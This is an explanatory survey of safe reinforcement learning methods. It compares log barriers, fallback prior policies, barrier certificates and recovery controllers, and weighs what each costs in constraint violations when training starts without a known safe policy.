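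This design suits a cold start because the scale adjusts to the robot's behaviour. Early in training, only the worst violations receive the full probability. As these become rarer, $c_i^{\max}$ falls and a small violation counts for more, so the constraint tightens without a schedule. A cost that is only 0 or 1 would lose this benefit, because every contact would count as equally severe.

*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the method for spacecraft that catch tumbling objects. It sets $p_i^{\max} = 1$ for hard constraints and a lower value for soft ones, to allow exploration and recovery. The penalty applies at the moment of impact, so good behaviour elsewhere in the episode can't offset a collision, as it could under a limit on average cost.

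## Starting from a policy already known to be safe

If every policy during training must stay within the cost limit, the first one must too. Methods designed to keep violations during training few or absent therefore usually avoid a cold start by assuming a starting policy already known to be feasible. With such a policy, the agent in the running example might creep along the edge of the floor and rarely reach the goal, at an average cost of 15, within the limit of 25.

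### An objective that exists only below the limit

Log-barrier methods build this assumption into their objective. They maximise

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta > 0$ sets the strength of the barrier. The second term falls towards minus infinity as cost approaches the limit, which discourages the policy from getting too close. At or above the limit, the logarithm is undefined, so the objective has no value for an infeasible policy.

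The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla J_r - \frac{\eta}{d - J_c}\,\nabla J_c.$$

The fraction acts as a Lagrange multiplier and, like the weight in RL-SGF, depends only on the current policy. The table shows both quantities for a limit of 25 and $\eta = 10$.

| Average cost | Room below the limit | Barrier term | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 27.1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | 16.1 | 2 |
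| 24 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 24.9 | 0.1 | −23.0 | 100 |
| 60 | −35 | undefined | −0.29 |

The last row shows the untrained robot. The gradient formula still produces a number for it, but with the wrong sign, so a program that didn't check feasibility would train the robot to touch more hazards. The method can't be used with a limit of zero, because no policy has a cost below zero.

The barrier also affects where training ends. If one unit of cost is worth two units of return, as in the earlier Lagrangian example, the two terms balance at a weight of 2, which occurs at a cost of 20. This policy earns 10 units less return than one exactly at the limit. With $\eta = 1$, cost would settle at 24.5 and the policy would earn 1 unit less return than one at the limit.

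A barrier alone does not keep training safe, because a large step can jump straight over the limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by limiting the length of each step to

$$\frac{m}{2|k| + \sqrt{\kappa m}}, \qquad m = d - J_c,$$

where $k$ is the slope of cost in the direction of the step and $\kappa$ bounds how fast that slope can change. A step of this length uses up at most half of the remaining room. From a cost of 20, the next policy can cost at most 22.5 and the one after that at most 23.75.

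The learner has to estimate $m$ and $k$ from a limited number of episodes, so the LB-SGD algorithm uses a pessimistic value for each. This requires many more episodes near the limit. In the analysis in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025), the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with $1/m^4$, so halving the remaining room, $m$, requires 16 times as many.

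### What the log-barrier papers guarantee

Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every set of parameters their algorithm tries is feasible. For general non-convex problems, including most that involve neural networks, they prove convergence only to an approximately stationary point. Ni and Kamgarpour apply the algorithm to CMDPs and prove that the final policy comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best return, apart from an error that depends on how expressive the policy class is. This requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as much data. A comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as much data. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe training has to use this many more samples.

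Both papers assume a known starting point strictly below the limit. Usmanova and colleagues point out that without one, even the first policy might be unsafe. Both papers also assume known bounds on how sharply the objectives can curve, and that any policy close to the limit can be changed in some direction that lowers cost at a minimum rate. This last assumption rules out a robot that is stuck just below the limit. For convergence, Ni and Kamgarpour also require the policy to remain somewhat random.

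They tested LB-SGD only in a small grid world. Two other methods also stayed feasible there, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand, while LB-SGD calculated its own. Outside a simulator, finding a safe step size by trial and error could itself cause constraint violations.

### Human feedback, where the first policy is not random

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a log barrier to train language models on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They start from a model that can already answer prompts, for instance after supervised fine-tuning, and assume that it meets every harmlessness threshold with some margin. The algorithm estimates gradients by trying out slightly altered copies of the model, and they prove that these copies also meet the thresholds with high probability.

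Their experiments show that starting from a safe policy does not by itself keep later policies safe. In a synthetic problem with six states and three constraints, both methods started from the uniformly random policy, which happened to be feasible. The primal-dual method then produced infeasible policies in about two thirds of its updates, while the log-barrier method produced none. The second experiment trained eight parameters of an adapter attached to a three-billion-parameter language model, and used other models to simulate the human judges. The primal-dual method produced infeasible policies in 43.5% of its updates, and the log-barrier method again produced none. However, the barrier made learning more cautious, and helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the primal-dual method.

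### A safe policy as a fallback

A log-barrier method uses the safe policy only as its starting point. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), keeps the safe policy available throughout training. It explores with a second policy and returns control to the safe one, called the prior policy, whenever further exploration might break the limit.

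SOOPER starts with a set of plausible models of how the environment responds to actions. The prior policy must have an expected cost of at most $d$ under every model in that set, but it need not be good at the task. Its expected future cost must also be no higher than that of a comparison policy, apparently the optimal one, from every state, including states the prior policy would never reach by itself.

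At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the robot takes it only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

$C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode. $\hat Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the prior policy. SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step.

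Suppose the robot may spend at most 25 steps on hazards and has already spent 10. The exploring policy would drive it into a gap between two hazards. The model predicts 6 more steps on hazards, but the robot has never been near the gap, so a penalty for uncertainty adds 12. The total is 28, which is over the limit, so the prior policy takes over. Later, with more data, the penalty might be only 3. The total would then be 19, and the robot could try the gap.

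This rule needs a positive limit $d$. If $d = 0$, the left-hand side can never be below the limit, so the prior policy would choose every action.

The exploring policy learns from simulated episodes in the learned model, where its mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would still earn. If that estimate is 4, a safe route with a return of 10 is better than handing over control, but a route with a return of 3 is not. Because the prior policy determines the value of stopping, the designer doesn't have to choose a termination penalty like the one in the maze task.

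A robot that maximized only return would not always find the best policy. The best route might look unsafe only because there is no data about it, and a robot that always takes the best route it can already certify as safe may never collect that data. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The switching rule still applies, so the robot explores at the limit of what it can certify and gradually extends that limit.

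### SOOPER's guarantee and results

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the regret, the total return lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best feasible policy. The bound grows more slowly than $N$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a model whose error bars contain the true values, and known limits on how abruptly the environment, reward and cost can change. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If the networks agree but are wrong about a hazard, the penalty will be too small and the guarantee will not hold.

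The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods that all started from the same prior policy. Two were standard constrained algorithms, CRPO and a primal-dual method. The third, SAILR, also switches to a backup policy.

In five simulated tasks, the prior policy came from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five, and it performed about as well as or better than every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit on the point robot's goal task, where the prior policy came from two million recorded steps, and on a pole-balancing task where its only input was small greyscale images.

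Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in its controls and position measurements. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covers only average cost and one obstacle layout. The size of the improvement also depends on how cautious the prior policy was.

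### A safe policy for every plausible environment

SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relies on a similar assumption but doesn't need to be given a particular policy. It starts from an approximate model of the environment and a bound on the model's error, which together define a class of plausible environments. The assumption is that at least one policy has an expected cost of at most $d - \Delta$ in all of them, for some margin $\Delta > 0$.

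Suppose the cost limit is 25, the margin is 2 and nobody knows how slippery the floor is. A policy then qualifies only if its cost is at most 23 on every plausible floor. A fast policy with a cost of 12 on a dry floor and 30 on a slippery one does not qualify, however likely the dry floor is, but a slower policy with costs of 12 and 22 does. SOOPER could also use the slower policy, but someone would have to provide it, whereas SBSRL requires only that it exists. This assumption still depends on good prior knowledge, because it fails if the plausible floors include one so slippery that every policy has a cost above 23.

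Checking a policy against infinitely many environments is impossible, so SBSRL draws a finite number of them at random and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in each. The proof needs at least one of these samples to be close to the real environment. If a single sample is close enough with probability $p$, the number of samples for a confidence of $1-\delta$ is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)}.$$

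With $p = 0.25\%$ and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 1,200 samples. In the paper's bound, doubling the number of state variables squares $p$ if everything else stays the same, which raises the requirement to about 480,000. Far fewer samples were enough to find safe policies in the experiments, but the guarantee does not cover runs that use so few.

SBSRL also handles exploration differently from SOOPER. Its policy pursues return unless the resulting episode would provide too little information, in which case a constraint forces it to explore. SBSRL adds no bonus for uncertain states because exploration bonuses are often sensitive to tuning, and a badly chosen one can make the robot explore too much or stop too early.

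### Growing a certified region with CRABS

SOOPER and SBSRL limit average cost, so both can tolerate some contacts. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim to avoid all unsafe states during training. They argue that algorithms that learn about safety only from observed costs can't do this, because such algorithms must first see unsafe episodes. Even on a simple pendulum task, earlier methods of this kind needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories.

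The CRABS algorithm starts from a policy that is safe but earns only trivial reward, with no recorded data and no model of the environment. For a robot among fixed obstacles, this policy could be to stand still. The designer also has to specify which states are unsafe, so the robot does not have to discover them through collisions, but it still has to learn which safe-looking states make a later collision unavoidable.

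For this purpose, CRABS learns a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that gives each state a number. The certificate has to meet three requirements:

- $h$ is at least 0 in the starting state;
- $h$ is negative in every unsafe state;
- from any state where $h$ is at least 0, the policy leads only to states where $h$ is again at least 0.

Together they imply that the policy never reaches an unsafe state. Consider a robot driving towards a wall that can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. If it brakes, a suitable certificate is

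$$h = \text{distance} - \frac{\text{speed}^2}{2}.$$

At 3 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, $h$ is 0.5 and the robot can stop in time. At the same speed and 4 metres from the wall, $h$ is −0.5, and the robot can no longer avoid the wall by braking, even though it has not touched anything yet.

The certified region depends on how precisely the robot's braking ability is known. If the data only show that it can slow down by at least 0.5 metres per second every second, the certificate must subtract the full square of the speed from the distance to the wall. At 5 metres from the wall, the robot may then drive no faster than 2.2 metres per second. The limit rises to 3.2 once further braking data, which the robot can collect without hitting the wall, establish the true figure of 1.

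CRABS repeats this process with neural networks instead of a formula. It collects data inside the certified region, improves its model, learns a new certificate and trains the policy for reward while requiring that the certificate still holds. It tests a certificate by searching for certified states from which the policy might leave the region, then trains the certificate on those states. An extra term in the objective favours larger regions.

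During data collection, CRABS samples several exploratory actions and takes one that the model predicts will keep the robot inside the region. If it predicts that none will, the certified policy acts. This works like SOOPER's switching rule, except that the robot cannot use up a cost budget before the certified policy takes over.

Luo and Ma report zero training violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards on the same tasks. One task was to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90°, so the best policy had to operate close to that limit. However, the tasks had only two to four state variables, and the method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee for the whole algorithm, because the learned model's error bars or the search for weak points in the certificate could be unreliable.

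### Known and unknown safe policies in theory

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares learning with and without a known safe policy. The results apply to episodic problems with finitely many states and actions, where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities or the costs.

If the learner has a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost, their first algorithm keeps every episode's expected cost within the limit with high probability. It runs the safe policy until a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. If the true cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the midpoint is 20. The algorithm then runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of return among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within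 the limit.

This approach learns more slowly when the safe policy's cost is close to the limit. The main term of the regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between them, so if the limit is 25, the term is ten times as large for a safe policy with a cost of 24 as for one with a cost of 15.

The second algorithm is given the cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. Liu and colleagues prove that its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. This is a soft total, so good episodes can offset bad ones. The constant can be very large. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, the leading term is about 400 million, before constant and logarithmic factors. No episode of that length can exceed its limit by more than 10, so the bound would allow 40 million episodes of the worst possible behaviour. Actual violations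 may be far lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Other results permit different kinds of violation:

- *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) requires zero violation under a hard total. Like *DOPE*, it assumes a given safe baseline policy.
- *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations during an initial estimation phase of limited length. With high probability, every policy after that phase is safe.
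- *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) allows violations throughout training but proves that serious ones become rare. At most about $K^\alpha/\varepsilon$ of $K$ episodes exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, with $\alpha$ below 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.9, a thousand times as many episodes would contain about 500 times as many serious violations, so their share would halve.

None of these theorems shows that a learner must have a safe policy in advance. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* calls the assumption necessary but does not prove it. Its reasons are that the learner starts with no information about the environment and that satisfying the constraint early on is difficult without a safe baseline policy. Liu and colleagues more cautiously say that zero violation may not be possible. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained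 MDPs* argues that a learner cannot explore an unknown problem without violations unless further assumptions are made, because it can only find out that an action is unsafe by trying it.

For example, suppose a robot must choose once between left and right. In one possible environment, left costs 1 and right costs nothing, and in the other, the costs are reversed. If the first policy goes left with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ in one environment and $1-p$ in the other, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them. If the cost limit is below 0.5, no first policy is feasible in both environments. The robot therefore needs some information before it starts, but this need not be a policy, since a sensor reading that rules out one environment would be enough.

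## Where the first safe policy comes from, and what it costs

A safety guarantee that assumes a safe initial policy does not cover how that policy was obtained. If a robot learned it by trial and error from random parameters, the robot faced the cold-start problem during that earlier training. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) also assumes a safe baseline policy, but suggests where to find one. Many engineered systems already have a controller verified as safe. Otherwise, a designer can train a policy to imitate expert demonstrations, or use a policy-gradient algorithm to minimize cost alone until it falls below the limit.

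The last suggestion is cost minimisation before return, much like CPO's recovery phase, except that the result goes to a different algorithm.

### Descending on cost to get a baseline

Huang and colleagues' SWEET framework needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. SWEET explores without any reward so that it can later plan for any reward a designer chooses, and it collects data by running a policy with occasional random actions. If costs are scaled so that no episode's total exceeds 1, acting at random with probability $\epsilon_0$ at each of $t$ steps raises the expected cost by at most $\epsilon_0 t$. The baseline's margin must be larger than that. With a limit of 25 hazard steps in 1,000 and a baseline cost of 15, the scaled margin is 0.01, so the robot could act at random at one step per episode with a probability of less than 1%.

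Suppose the designer obtains this baseline with CPO's recovery updates. In the running example, each update lowers cost by 2, so going from 60 to below 15 takes 23 updates of 20 episodes each. The robot spends about 17,500 time steps on hazards along the way, compared with about 15,000 when CPO only had to bring the limit of 25 within reach.

Once the baseline exists, SWEET keeps every exploration policy within the limit with high probability. Up to constant factors, it needs as many episodes as comparable algorithms that ignore safety. The paper's title refers to this result, which doesn't count any episodes used to obtain the baseline.

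A baseline learned from cost alone may perform badly, like the robot that learned to stay out of the corridor. SWEET can tolerate this because it chooses the policy with the highest model uncertainty among those that a pessimistic estimate certifies as safe, rather than improving the baseline directly. This draws exploration away from the baseline's usual behavior.

### SPoRt: a certified policy with an uncounted past

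*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts from a safe base policy and adapts it to a task while bounding the probability of a violation. In the paper's experiment, a simulated point robot must reach a goal within a time limit without first entering a hazard, so entering a hazard and running out of time both count as violations.

Cloete and colleagues trained the base policy with SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a standard algorithm that reuses old data and encourages random behaviour. The robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.25 for entering the hazard, and the task became harder over five stages. The researchers mention "several violations" during training but give no count. Training took 100,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so there were at least 1,000 episodes, and each could end in contact with the hazard.

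They argue that these violations don't affect their results, which concern only the finished base policy and what comes after it. This is true of the theorem. But repeating the procedure for a real robot would still involve contacts during training, for which they suggest a simulator or a safety harness, followed by validation in the real environment.

Validation has a price too. If $k$ of $N$ test episodes break the requirement, the true violation probability is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where

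$$\beta = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer violations if the true rate were $\epsilon$. Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 test episodes and obtained a bound of 0.009 with $\beta = 10^{-7}$. These figures imply that roughly 45 of the test episodes had violations. The episodes averaged 14 steps, so testing took about 140,000 steps, more than training did.

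A robot with longer episodes needs many more test steps. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of episodes are unsafe takes about 3,000 test episodes, provided none of them fails. In the running example, that is three million steps, almost a third of a typical training run.

### How far the certificate stretches

The certificate covers only the base policy. To extend it, SPoRt requires that the new policy never makes any action more than $\alpha$ times as probable as the base policy does. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the probability of any particular unsafe trajectory can then grow by a factor of at most $\alpha^T$, which gives

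$$\epsilon_{\text{task}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

This holds without any knowledge of how the environment works. Before each action, including during training, the algorithm enforces it by replacing the policy it is training with the closest one that keeps to the ratio.

The exponent makes the bound very loose. To keep it useful, Cloete and colleagues reduced the control frequency tenfold and cut the maximum episode length to 21 steps. Even so, the bound rises from 0.009 to 0.1 at $\alpha = 1.12$ and reaches 1, where it gives no guarantee, at about $\alpha = 1.25$. At $\alpha = 1.12$ the robot reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0, a gain of 2%. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the same increase in the bound would limit $\alpha$ to 1.0024, so no action could become more than 0.24% more probable.

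The robot's actual behaviour was much safer than the bound guaranteed. When it trained under the ratio constraint with $\alpha = 100$, it needed only 12 steps on average. A bound computed afterwards from 1,000 test episodes was about 0.025, the same as for small values of $\alpha$. But this later bound comes from testing a finished policy, so it isn't available to a robot that must be safe from its first episode.

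### SafeExplorer: counting the falls

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) do count what it took to obtain their safe policy. Their robots learn to run or walk, and the harm to avoid is a fall. A second controller, the recovery policy, takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt stray too far from a normal standing pose, and returns control once the robot is upright again. The permitted distance starts small and grows during training, so the learner gradually controls the robot more of the time.

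Each recovery policy was trained from scratch with SAC. It was rewarded for staying upright and close to the normal pose, and every reward term for forward motion or speed was set to zero. As in the two-phase methods, a safety phase comes before a task phase, but here each phase has its own network. Episodes began with random joint angles, sometimes close to a fall, so that the recovery policy would train on the kinds of state a learner gets into.

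The table gives the number of falls for plain PPO and for SafeExplorer, averaged over ten task-training seeds. The Go1 is a commercial four-legged robot, simulated here.

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer, task training | Recovery training | SafeExplorer, total | Reduction, task training only | Reduction, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 183 | 255× | 21× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 18,589 | 43× | 2.0× |
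| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 6,299 | 21× | 2.8× |

On the ant, 95% of the falls happened before task training began. The recovery policy fell about once every 113 steps while it was learning, roughly twice as often as PPO did on the full task. Its starting positions explain at least part of this. The half-cheetah's count of 168 is less reliable than the others because it depends on an earlier version of the training program, whose rule for when an episode had failed no longer exists.

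Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that their method shifts falls to a pretraining phase, where they are controlled and do little harm, rather than eliminating them. On hardware, this phase would need a rig that can hold the robot and place it in positions from which it may fall. It would also take 28 to 69 hours of robot operation, based on the length of the pretraining runs.

### Spreading the bill over several robots

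A recovery policy knows nothing about the task, so several training runs can share it. If $F_{\text{PPO}}$ is the number of falls with PPO, $F_{\text{task}}$ the number in task training and $F_{\text{rec}}$ the number in recovery training, then over $n$ runs the reduction is

$$\frac{F_{\text{PPO}}}{F_{\text{task}} + F_{\text{rec}}/n}.$$

For the ant, it grows from 2.0 with one run to 8.5 with five and 29 with 40, the number of runs in the study that used the recovery policy. For the Go1, the figures are 2.8, 9.1 and 18. A company that trains many tasks on one type of robot could reasonably ignore most of what it took to get the first safe policy, but someone who trains one robot once cannot.

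Plain PPO is also a weak baseline. Daneshmand and colleagues ran CPO and PPO-Lagrangian too, both without a recovery policy, with a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. With CPO, the ant fell 838 times, slightly fewer than with SafeExplorer in task training alone and about 1/22 of SafeExplorer's total. The half-cheetah fell 17 times with CPO and 9 times with PPO-Lagrangian, compared with SafeExplorer's total of 183. A constrained method is therefore the better choice for both robots if the only concern is the number of falls in a single run.

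On the ant, SafeExplorer's advantage is performance. It earned 2,698, against 1,153 for CPO and 1,530 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the Go1, it fell less often than either method, even counting falls during recovery training. PPO-Lagrangian fell 12,859 times, and CPO fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as PPO. The constrained methods also exceeded their own limit on both the ant and the Go1.

### When the safe policy is unreliable

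The ant's recovery policy failed in 8.7% of its interventions, over 40 times the rate on the half-cheetah. Daneshmand and colleagues blame the policy's training reward, which penalised strong movements that an ant needs to catch itself. They kept the policy on purpose, because a recovery controller on real hardware will also be imperfect.

Two other methods, both adapted from published algorithms, used the same recovery policy and did worse than PPO did without one. They fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times on the ant and earned almost no reward. Both recorded what happened during a rescue as if the learner's own action had caused it, so a learner that proposed a bad action and was rescued got misleading evidence about that action. The adaptations left out some components of the original algorithms, so these results don't show how well the originals would perform.

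SafeExplorer uses the whole episode's return but adjusts the learner only for the steps it controlled:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the region in which the learner has control, and $R(\tau)$ is the return of the episode. The indicator is 1 inside $\mathcal{R}$ and 0 outside, so the recovery policy's actions drop out of the sum. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this is an unbiased gradient for the combined behaviour of the two controllers. Their practical algorithm adds the usual PPO approximations, so the proof only partly covers it.

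On the ant, SafeExplorer needed more than an unbiased gradient. It passed the study's performance threshold on all ten seeds when it included a term that makes the learner imitate the recovery policy only in rescues that ended with the robot upright. No version without this term passed on more than two seeds. A softer weighting, which let the learner copy some actions from failed rescues, reduced reward and increased falls. The quality of demonstrations matters here, and a record of whether each rescue succeeded was enough to filter them.

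Some recovery policies are too weak to use with any filter. On a two-legged walker, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning the task. The reward a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict these failures. A better predictor was how often the policy could rescue the robot from states where the robot would otherwise certainly fall. Measuring this takes little compute, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend doing it before any task training starts.

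Even a good recovery policy may have to remain active after training. By the end of training, it no longer intervened on the half-cheetah or the ant, but it still controlled the Go1 for about 5% of the steps. The Go1's low number of falls is therefore a result of the trained policy and the recovery policy working together.

### A guide trained in a controlled setting

*Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão et al., 2022) presents an earlier form of the method described above, in which a guide that has learned to explore safely helps a second policy learn the task. The guide, called SaGui, is allowed to commit violations during its own training. As with SPoRt, the published evaluation excludes violations from this initial training.

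The guide learns without observing the goal. For it to be safe in the real task, any two situations that give it the same observations must have the same expected future cost, whatever the robot does next. The position of a goal on an open floor meets this condition. The weight of a load might not, because a heavily loaded robot takes longer to stop and a guide that can't sense the load would brake too late.

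In the real task, a new policy called the student learns to reach the goal. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of sharing control between the student and the guide. One gradually reduces the guide's share of the actions. The other lets the student start every episode and, after the first unsafe step, gives the guide control for the rest of the episode.

The student also earns a bonus for acting as the guide would:

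$$r' = r + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the student's own cost constraint. With $\lambda = 2$, an action that the guide takes half the time is worth 7.8 more than one it takes 1% of the time. The bonus fades as $\lambda$ falls.

They tested the method on three navigation tasks, with ten seeds each. Only the version that hands over after the first costly step stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all three. The version that gradually reduces the guide's share exceeded the limit on the two harder tasks. The student exceeded the limit early in training when it collected all the data itself, and did not learn a good safe policy when the guide collected all the data.

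The successful rule can't work with a limit of zero because the guide takes over only after the agent has touched a hazard. It prevents later contacts in the same episode, but not the first. SafeExplorer's guide takes over when the robot is a set distance from its normal pose, which happens before any harm, but this requires a designer who knows which poses precede a fall.

### How a safe start can be lost

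Yang and colleagues tried continuing to train the safe policy on the new task, which is simpler than training a student. They trained CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC to cover ground under the cost constraint, then switched to the real reward. The safe start did not make either method safer, and it may have done harm.

A trained network may adapt poorly to a new reward. The problem was most visible for SAC, where the reward critic carried over as well. That critic had learned to assign high value to movement in any direction, so its estimates were a poor guide for the policy's first updates when the task was to reach a goal. A warm start from recorded data carries a similar risk. The data include few examples of actions that the safe policy avoids, so the critic may overestimate the value of one of them. The first updates would then make that action more likely, and the error would show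 up when the robot tried it.

A Lagrangian method can lose a safe start even with perfect critics, because it learns a weight on cost as well as a policy. The table uses the earlier toy model, with its limit of 25, to compare two safe starts with the original cold start.

| Start | Highest average cost | Updates until the highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 60, λ = 0 | 79 | 4 |
| Cost 15, λ = 0 | 70 | 8 |
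| Cost 15, λ = 2 | 35 | 14 |

If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the safe policy delays the overshoot by a few updates but barely reduces it, because the algorithm still has no penalty when cost passes 25. Starting $\lambda$ at the right value helps much more, but cost still overshoots by 10 because $\lambda$ falls while the policy is under the limit.

A safe initial policy protects training only if the training method keeps using it. SPoRt limits how far the new policy may move from the initial one, SaGui and SafeExplorer let the initial policy take over, and SWEET runs it until the model is accurate enough to certify other policies as safe.

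### Demonstrations, recordings and models

When the first policy comes from recorded data, as in LexiSafe, any accidents happened during data collection. Daneshmand and colleagues prefer recorded data when a suitable dataset already exists, and a recovery policy when it would cost less than collecting a dataset.

Demonstrations by a skilled driver involve few collisions, but they rarely show what to do when the robot is already in trouble. A policy that imitates them will make small mistakes and reach positions the driver never visited, where it has no example to follow. More demonstrations of the same clean driving do little to fix this. Recordings that begin in difficult positions would help more, which is why SafeExplorer's recovery training starts the robot in awkward positions.

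Daneshmand and colleagues note that the recovery policy could be a model predictive controller instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, though they did not use such a controller in their experiments. It uses equations for the robot's motion to plan a few moments ahead, so it doesn't need to learn from falls. This would remove the cold start from this stage, as long as the equations stay accurate when the robot is about to fall.
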